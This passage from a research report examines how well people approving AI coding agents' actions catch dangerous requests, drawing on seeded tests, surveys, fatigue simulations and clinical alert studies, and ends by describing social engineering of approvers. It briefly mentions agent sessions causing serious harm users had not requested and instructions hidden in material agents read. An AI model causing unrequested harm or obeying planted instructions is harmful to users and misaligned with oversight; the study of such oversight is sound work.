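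The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, six of which were harmful. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the harmful requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth design used the same facts as the log and also stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. With that design, participants approved 24.2%, though the difference from the plain log could be due to chance.

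Participants made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so tiredness can't explain much of the 55%. The better-informed participants took longer, with a median of 33 to 39 seconds per decision compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. Even with the best design, they let through nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

### One dangerous command per session

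The largest direct test of approvers is a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage. This is a seeded test, which places a known-bad request among real ones to measure whether the approver catches it.

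The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People alone caught six, while the automated check alone caught 800. The other two cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
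| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people and the automated check made mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they caught six. Adding all the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Catch rates also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. If they had kept to the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 of the misses (96%) would still have happened. Even after 50 prompts, most of the commands testers missed were probably ones they would have missed at the start too.

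If attention drops most sharply at the second exposure, as Anderson and colleagues found, much of the habituation may come before even an early measurement. Professional testers may also have clicked through thousands of similar prompts in previous jobs. So the 83% may include some earlier habituation, along with choice and inability. Unless the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, the later decline could instead have occurred because fast clickers were more common among the people who had reached 50 prompts.

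The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. People have little reason to study a command if they believe nothing in a test environment can do real harm. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make it look routine.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before making it the default for most subscribers. In its announcement, the company reported what share of dangerous commands each side caught but not how many harmless ones each side refused, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, with a result of 800 to 6, the bias would have to be large to change the ranking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted in a blog post that "confirmation fatigue is real", but pointed out that the automated check missed 11%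 of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

Data from real use avoid the problem of an artificial setting. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

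### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite from an earlier report. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because a perfect approver would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The rise from 93% could mean that users became less attentive or that agents made fewer harmful requests.

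After 50 prompts, testers in the trial refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. The two groups are different people, but if the testers refused harmless prompts at a rate near 3%, they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones late in a session.

When Claude presents a plan for approval, however, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are plainly still able to say no. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, it usually comes up much less often than a command, and rejecting a bad one saves the user from unwanted work. Plans are also more likely to need changes, which could by itself explain much of the gap in rejection rates. The gap is evidence against general exhaustion, but it doesn't show how closely people read either kind of request. For an operations manager, it is a reason to prefer one request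 to approve a purchasing plan over 20 requests to approve its individual steps.

### What developers report

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these users, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

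The survey results don't support blaming approval without close review on careless people. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). This association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained it. Developers of safety-critical systems were also laxer than others on six of the seven types of action.

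Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to code, less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The link could also arise because people who like checking details do so everywhere.

People report paying more attention than the trial suggests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

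Neither survey is representative of all developers, and neither measured what people caught. If nearly half of approvers say they read carefully but only about one in seven refuses a dangerous command, then either people overestimate their care or careful reading often isn't enough. Both explanations are plausible, and only a seeded test on the same people could distinguish them.

### Why catch rates differ between studies

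The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 45% of harmful requests with a conventional prompt, more than three times the rate in the 1,053-person trial. The difficulty of the requests can't explain the gap, because the volunteers had been told less than they needed to know, while the testers in the trial faced a clearly dangerous command.

Part of the explanation is that the volunteers' only task was to review requests, while the testers were trying to complete coding work and each prompt interrupted them.

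The studies also differed greatly in how common bad requests were. Half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were harmful. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 actions went beyond the user's request, and people who reviewed every action caught about 60% of those. Each tester in the trial saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to model such judgments, shows why the rarity of harmful requests matters even to an approver who never tires. Suppose the approver scores each request by how suspicious it seems and refuses any that score above some cutoff. Scores vary, but harmful requests average two standard deviations higher than harmless ones. If half the requests are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best cutoff is midway between the two averages. With that cutoff, the approver catches 84% of harmful requests and wrongly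 refuses 16% of harmless ones.

Now suppose only one request in 50 is harmful. With the old cutoff, about nine refusals in ten would be mistakes. The cutoff that minimizes errors is much higher and catches only 17% of harmful requests, even though the approver is just as able to tell harmful requests from safe ones. (The match with the testers' early catch rate is a coincidence.) If a miss counts ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, the best cutoff catches 58%, so a company can offset some of the effect of rarity by making refusals less burdensome for the approver.

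None of these studies varied rarity alone, so it is unknown how much of the gap rarity explains. But given the direction of the effect, experiments in which half the requests are harmful probably overestimate how well approvers perform. In a company where one request in several thousand is harmful, the operations manager may do worse than the volunteers did, even with a better screen.

### Can asking more often be less safe?

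If approvers become less reliable as requests accumulate, then a company might make itself less safe by asking for more approvals. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a guard, meaning software that decides which actions need a person's approval, that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. Most people would assume that the second is safer. But a reviewer with five requests can read them all closely, while the three-hundredth of 500 may get a reflexive yes. The argument rests on four premises:

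1. An approver catches a smaller share of harmful requests as the number of requests grows.
2. The extra requests that a broader rule sends are mostly harmless.
3. Harmless and harmful requests use up the same attention.
4. The harm that gets through because of lower attention exceeds the harm that the broader rule newly brings to the approver.

Escalating more actions can stop fewer harmful ones if the extra requests lower the approver's catch rate, which is the share of escalated harmful actions they reject. If the approver answers every request, the share of harmful actions stopped is the share escalated multiplied by the catch rate. Suppose a narrow rule escalates 80% of harmful actions and the approver, with 20 requests a day, catches 60% of those. Approval then stops 48% of harmful actions. If a broad rule escalates every action but the approver's catch rate falls to 40% under 200 requests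 a day, approval stops 40%.

To see how this might play out, Turan simulated a reviewer whose reliability r, the chance of catching a harmful request, depends on the number of requests reviewed so far, called the load:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, load − C))

The reviewer catches every harmful request among the first C, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a harmful one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% through the 25th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

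The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, which Turan chose to be hard and labeled by hand. The guard scored each action for risk, escalated those above a threshold and let the rest run. Lowering the threshold produced more escalations, and the share of dangerous actions that got through first fell and then rose:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
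|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity in Turan's simulation, escalating all requests was worse than escalating about two-thirds of them. But Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. A reviewer who is assumed to start failing after 25 requests will do worse with 125, so the result follows from the assumption and cannot confirm it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulates fatigue by assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely, so it adds no independent evidence.

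Approvers do seem to become less reliable as prompts accumulate, but they start at a much lower level than Turan assumes. Turan treats a fresh reviewer as perfect, and calls this assumption optimistic, while the fresh testers in Anthropic's trial caught about 17% of harmful actions. If a broad rule keeps the approver permanently at the late-session rate of 5% and a narrow rule keeps them at 17%, the narrow rule is safer when it escalates more than 29% of harmful actions. If the broad rule instead gives the trial's overall rate of 13.6%, the narrow rule has to escalate more than 80%. So asking less often could easily be safer. But even a narrow rule that escalated every harmful action would stop only 17% of them, so the company would gain more from better information or another kind of check.

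The Swedish nurses are a counterexample to the claim that judgment always declines as people make more decisions. The decline may depend on how repetitive the requests are. If so, adding ten varied, difficult requests might do less damage than adding ten identical ones. Turan's formula also leaves out recovery, whereas real approvers take breaks and go home. The argument doesn't apply below the reviewer's capacity, so a manager who can handle 25 requests well and receives 15 should see them all.

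It is easier to accept that the extra requests are mostly harmless, because a guard that ranks actions at all sensibly escalates the riskiest first, and users already approve nearly everything they see. Turan's own test set, by contrast, labels 83 actions dangerous and only 42 safe, but the 83 include 52 that merely needed approval, some of which a sensible reviewer might have allowed. People would probably disagree about the labels too. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three types of reviewer, the pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45.

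Approvers may be able to save their attention for risky requests, in which case a hundred requests to read a file wouldn't necessarily make them less careful about a request to delete one. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People also get used to warnings more slowly when the warnings vary in appearance, so a company could make its riskiest requests look different from the rest. But approvers have to notice the difference, and most of the testers approved a command that was clearly dangerous.

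The comparison also depends on what happens to the actions that nobody reviews, which in Turan's simulation are allowed to run. If the software instead blocks some of them or sends them to an automated check, asking the approver less often reduces safety by less, and the case for a narrow rule is stronger. Where the argument holds, an attacker can exploit it by flooding the approver with harmless requests.

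A company could measure how its own approver's catch rate changes over the day by placing seeded tests at random times, but this is slow with a single approver. To distinguish a catch rate of 17% from one of 5% with conventional statistical confidence, the company would need about 105 tests early in the day and 105 late, which would take around ten months at one test per working day. Testing more often would be quicker, but it would also make bad requests more common, and the approver would probably catch a larger share of them for that reason alone.

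## Rubber-stamping: evidence from clinical alerts and clinical advice systems

Rubber-stamping is approving a request without examining it in a way that could have led to a refusal. Suppose two operations managers each answer the same 1,000 requests, 30 of which are bad. One refuses the 30 bad ones, and the other refuses 30 at random, which stops about one bad request on average and has a 40% chance of stopping none. Both approve 97% of requests, as Claude Code's users do, so a company can't tell from the approval rate which kind of manager it has.

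The careful manager refuses bad requests more often than good ones, and the random one doesn't. Let p be the share of requests that are bad, c the catch rate, and f the share of good requests that the approver refuses. The overall refusal rate is then

pc + (1 − p)f

When p = 0.03, a careful manager (c = 1, f = 0) and a random one (c = f = 0.03) both have a refusal rate of 3%. The company needs to know c − f, which is 1 for the careful manager and 0 for the random one.

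A gap of 0 means that the approver gives no protection, but it doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because someone who reads every request carefully but can't tell good ones from bad will also score 0. The share of approvals that turned out well is no better a test than the approval rate, because almost any approver scores well on it when bad requests are rare. The random manager approves 970 requests, and about 941 of them (97%) are good.

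### Seeded tests, later reviews and timing

A seeded test like Anthropic's measures c directly. For the operations manager, the planted request could be a payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record. The company also needs f, which it can estimate from ordinary requests.

A few tests give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the manager catches 17 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The tests also have to resemble real requests. Tests that are cruder than a real fraud overstate the catch rate, and if they always arrive on Monday mornings, the manager may learn to be careful at that time.

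Reviewing a sample of past decisions avoids the need for artificial requests. A second person looks at old requests, ideally without seeing what the approver decided, and judges which ones deserved a refusal. The sample has to include both approvals and refusals. Suppose the approver refused 30 of 1,000 requests, and the reviewer finds that 10 of those 30 were bad. The reviewer then checks 100 of the 970 approvals and finds two bad requests, which suggests about 19 among all the approvals. The approver therefore caught about 10 of 29 bad requests, or 34%. A third bad request among the 100 would have lowered the estimate to 26%, so a company with few bad requests needs a large sample. Reviewers also can't count harm they fail to recognize.

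The time an approver spends on a request limits how closely they could have examined it. A manager who approves a page-long request in one second hasn't read it, though one who takes five minutes may have spent them on something else. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took staff about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds each. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology* (2026), a cancer-care study with only 26 such alerts, the median time per alert was 7 seconds. Five to seven seconds may be enough for a doctor who already knows about the problem, but not for one who needs to open the patient's chart.

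### What doctors do with drug alerts

Hospitals have studied this problem for more than 20 years. When a doctor enters a prescription, software compares it with the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and go ahead, often after choosing a reason from a list.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians compared the overrides with guidelines and patients' records. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between two drugs.

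The override rate is a poor guide to how well doctors respond to alerts. In one intensive care study in the review, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. Although the outpatient doctors had the lower override rate, they wrongly dismissed about 55 of every 100 alerts, compared with about 10 for the intensive care doctors.

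More recent research has not narrowed these ranges. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The paper found that researchers had no consistent way to measure alert fatigue.

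Doctors are right to dismiss many alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a check of a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. About 88% of the model's alerts were false alarms. A doctor who rubber-stamped by dismissing every alert unread would therefore have been right about 88% of the time.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined what doctors at 36 primary care practices near Boston did after they overrode an alert. The practices' software had been pruned for years to remove false alarms. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 included 45 overrides for drug combinations that could make a patient's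 blood pressure drop sharply.

Appropriate overrides often depended on a promise, such as "will monitor as recommended". The researchers checked patients' records for 121 appropriate overrides with that reason, and the prescriber had done the monitoring in only 35.5% of them. Across all types of reason, prescribers followed through on 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. Those 214 made up 43% of all overrides in the sample.

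A reason picked from a menu is weak evidence that anyone thought about the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts and gave no reason for 13% of the overrides. If a company makes its approver pick a reason before approving a payment, the approver will often pick the first one on the list. The reason becomes useful if it commits the approver to something a colleague can check, such as having phoned the supplier.

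These studies rarely measure the catch rate, the share of real dangers that doctors heed, because they review the alerts that doctors overrode but not the ones they accepted. In the Boston practices, prescribers accepted 9,883 alerts. Assuming the reviewed overrides were typical, prescribers heeded about 67% of the real dangers if every accepted alert warned of one, and about 51% if only half did. But the reviewed overrides came from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so even this range is a guess.

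There is even less evidence about harm to patients. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined it, though all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found only one study that reported outcomes for allergy alerts, in which overrides seldom led to harm.

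### Repetition, workload and the passing of years

High override rates could come from overwork, from seeing the same alert too often, or from both. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues separated these two causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

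Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder. But the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. More than a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders were such repeats. The results for drug alerts were less clear, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate little room to fall.

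This fits the results for the Swedish nurses, whose judgment also held up through a full day's work. It fits less well with the habituation experiments. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no pattern of declining acceptance over the following months. But monthly averages could miss a drop at the second or third exposure, when brain scans show the sharpest fall in attention.

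A doctor who considered an alert in March may have good reason to dismiss the same one in April. An agent that asks the operations manager to approve the same delivery every day creates a similar problem. The software could show that the manager approved an identical request yesterday and highlight anything that has changed since, so that the manager doesn't mistake a request with a new account number for another repeat.

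Override rates have risen at some hospitals. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two academic medical centers where doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. In another study, the rate rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006. Override rates alone don't show whether doctors had become less careful or the software had begun to raise more irrelevant alerts.

Override rates don't always rise over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Doctors overrode 40% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of taking such a painkiller before, and 4% of the rest. These doctors were therefore not dismissing alerts at random, whether or not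 previous use was a good medical reason to override them.

A company can run the same check on its own approver without seeded tests. If the operations manager refuses payments to new accounts no more often than routine payments to old ones, they are probably not looking at the account.

### What changed doctors' responses

One common remedy is to sort alerts by severity. In the Boston practices, a life-threatening interaction forced the prescriber to discontinue one of the drugs before going on. A serious one allowed an override with a reason, and a minor one appeared on the screen without interrupting. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often a similar system at a specialty hospital stopped a faulty prescription:

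| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different kinds of error, so the label alone may not explain the differences. Where a mandatory alert leaves the doctor no way to proceed, a high figure reflects the software's rule rather than the doctor's attention. The clearest finding, at the bottom of the table, is that reminders made up 42% of all alerts and changed one prescription in a hundred.

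Removing irrelevant alerts is the obvious next step. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, calculated that refining 14 rules and switching off four alerts would eliminate about 32% of the alerts in one hospital's most severe category. They also cite a system that cut high-potassium alerts by 92.8% by accounting for each patient's risk.

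Fewer alerts save doctors time, but a lower override rate afterwards doesn't prove that they are paying more attention. Suppose doctors accept 10 of 100 alerts, rightly override 80 and wrongly override 10. If the hospital removes 50 of the false alarms, doctors who behave as before will override 40 of the remaining 50. The override rate falls from 90% to 80%, yet they still miss the same 10 dangers. A company that trims its approval rules will see its statistics improve in the same way, and needs seeded tests to find out whether the catch rate has changed.

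Hospitals also make some alerts harder to dismiss. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which usually requires only an acknowledgment, from a hard stop, which blocks the order or requires significant action before it can go through, such as consulting a pharmacist. An approval gate is a hard stop for the agent, but the approver can clear it with one click, like a soft stop.

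Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan required more than a click to override some drug interaction alerts. To prescribe two drugs whose official labels warn against combining them, a doctor had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a year of these alerts and counted 170 cases after merging repeats. Doctors obtained the password and went ahead in 65.3% of them, and cancelled the order in the rest.

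The hospital had no comparison group without passwords, so nobody can say how many of the cancellations the password caused. The researchers found no harm from the interactions in the records of patients whose doctors went ahead. They argue that those doctors must have known about the danger, since the doctors had to contact a pharmacist. But nearly all the doctors gave their reason as "others", and the system didn't log what the pharmacist had told them. Some doctors misunderstood the screen and pressed "cancel" to dismiss the alert, which cancelled the prescription, so they had to order it again.

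Nasuhara and colleagues worried that the passwords were an excessive burden, even though an alert appeared for only about one prescription in 185. An approver who had to call the supplier before releasing each of 20 payments a day would soon want the rule dropped, but a call about one unusual payment a week might be worth the time.

A hard stop can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a near-hard-stop alert that caused clinically important delays in treatment. The same review found that interruptive alerts are the only type supported by randomized trials. Studies of non-interruptive alerts also had positive results, but none was randomized.

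### How an agent's request differs from a drug alert

A drug alert warns a doctor about a plan the doctor made, whereas an AI agent proposes the plan itself and a person has to spot any problems. A doctor who overrides an alert has usually met the patient, chosen the drug and formed a reason for it, and is trusting their own judgment over the software. An operations manager who approves an agent's bad payment is trusting the software over any doubts of their own.

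Deep distrust of computers would therefore make someone a dangerous prescriber but a fairly safe approver, so we can't use an 80% override rate among doctors to predict how many bad requests a manager will approve. Alert studies are still informative about what both jobs involve, a stream of mostly harmless interruptions that one click will clear.

Experiments with clinical advice systems come closer to agent approval, because the machine proposes a diagnosis and the clinician accepts or rejects it. Accepting a wrong diagnosis despite available evidence against it is automation bias. Experiments in which researchers plant the wrong advice are a form of seeded test.

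Clinicians in these experiments still aren't in quite the same position as an approver. They have to produce their own answer, while an approver can just say yes. Most of the randomized evidence also comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), so mistakes don't harm patients.

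### When the advice is wrong

In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

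Those averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. Doctors were also free to ignore the model, and NEJM Clinician, a journal's digest of new research, reports that about 70% consulted it.

The trial doesn't show how the doctors would have scored without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. As Sánchez points out, it also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the errors even though it didn't prevent them.

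Other research suggests that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. People defer to human advisers too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

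Doctors also reject correct advice. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done much better by copying the model. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found that examiners looking for disease in the esophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16% of cases and got the diagnosis wrong as a result. Telling an approver to be more suspicious may therefore lead them to refuse more good actions as well as more bad ones, without making them better at telling the two apart.

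A high acceptance rate can be the right response to a good system. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before they saw the AI's answer. When their diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 79.2% of the time, and 95.9% of those switches led to the correct diagnosis. They accepted 16 wrong AI answers and rejected at least 33 wrong ones, so they caught at least two-thirds of the AI's errors in these cases.

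That is far better than the 13.6% in the coding trial. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason is that the clinicians committed to a diagnosis first. An operations manager could similarly write down the expected price of steel before opening the agent's order, at least for the few orders that justify the extra work.

### Experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), the best-known experiment on the effect of experience, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

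*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The table's aneurysm columns show how often readers rated those scans as entirely normal.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated normal, no AI | Scans rated normal, false AI finding |
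|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of mammogram readers performed almost equally well. A company that judged its approvers while its agents were behaving well could likewise wrongly conclude that a novice is as good as a veteran. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the figures of around 80% as results with correct suggestions, though they are sometimes mistaken for unaided performance. The aneurysm study does include an unaided comparison, but it had so few readers that its result for the most experienced group could be due to chance.

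Across the wider literature, experience helps less consistently. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 11 studies of whether expertise changes how clinicians act on AI recommendations. In four, experts followed the recommendations less often than novices did, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. Following advice less often is useful only when the advice is bad. A later version, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), separated correct from incorrect advice where the studies allowed it, and reports that experts were less susceptible to incorrect advice.

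This research looked at clinicians' experience in their own field, so it gives no reason to expect that a manager's years in purchasing would help them review database requests.

People may also lose skill once a machine does the work. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% in the three months before their centers introduced AI detection to 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in patients could explain the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, a manager who stops buying steel because the agents do it may also slowly lose the knowledge that made them a good approver.

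### Helping people notice bad advice

People seem to catch bad advice more often when it is easy to check. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI has helped doctors find growths and tumors but not reason through open-ended cases. When AI draws a box around part of an image, a doctor can check it at a glance, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of the trials tested this explanation. If it is right, it is another reason to show an approver the old and new account numbers side by side.

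Warning signals can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

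The rating and the light came from averaging the assessments of three other AI models, so the doctors may have scored higher because they had a second opinion rather than because they examined the advice more closely. A second opinion would still be useful, but a company that adds such a light to its approval screen should test what its approver does when the light is wrong.

People can miss more when a system gives no warning than when they have no system at all. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that a green "low risk" label on an agent's request could make the operations manager less likely to spot a fraud than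 if the request had no label.

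## Deceiving or pressuring the approver

Social engineering means getting what you want by deceiving or pressuring a person instead of breaking into a computer. A social engineer can get an approver to say yes by misleading them or by giving them something to lose if they refuse. Approval fatigue can cause errors that nobody intends, but a social engineer intends the error and chooses the story and the moment to suit the approver. A company's catch rate on its own seeded tests is therefore a poor guide to how its approver would handle a determined fraudster.

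An attacker can manipulate an approver in three ways. The first is to lie about who is asking, as when a fraudster poses as the finance director and orders a payment. The second is to lie about what the approval will do, as when a "routine update" changes a supplier's bank details. The third is to make refusing unpleasant through urgency, blame or repetition, which can work even on an approver who hasn't been deceived. Attacks often combine these.

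### Why one approver concentrates the risk

An attacker who wants money from the company in the example knows to target the operations manager, whose approval alone is enough for any request. No colleague sees the request, so nobody else can point out that it looks odd, and nobody else hears about failed attempts unless the manager mentions them.

Failed attempts matter because the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

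1 − (1 − p)^n

Even an approver who seems fairly reliable, falling for only one attempt in 20 (p = 0.05), gives an attacker about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The chance passes 50% at the 14th attempt.

Attempts on the same person are rarely independent, though. If 5% of people always fall for a particular trick and the rest never do, repeating it 20 times on one approver works only 5% of the time. In that case, a shared inbox is worse than a single approver, because trying the trick once on each of 20 people who can approve alone gives the attacker a 64% chance of success.

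Repeated requests can also wear an approver down. If the chance of approval starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 18% if the chance of approval stays at 1% per attempt.

Reporting refused attempts makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt still has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), but the approver reports one in five of the attempts they refuse, and a report ends the attack. The attacker's chance of succeeding within 20 attempts then falls from 64% to 21%. A single approver therefore needs somebody to report to, even if that person can't approve anything.

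### Uber: repeated login requests

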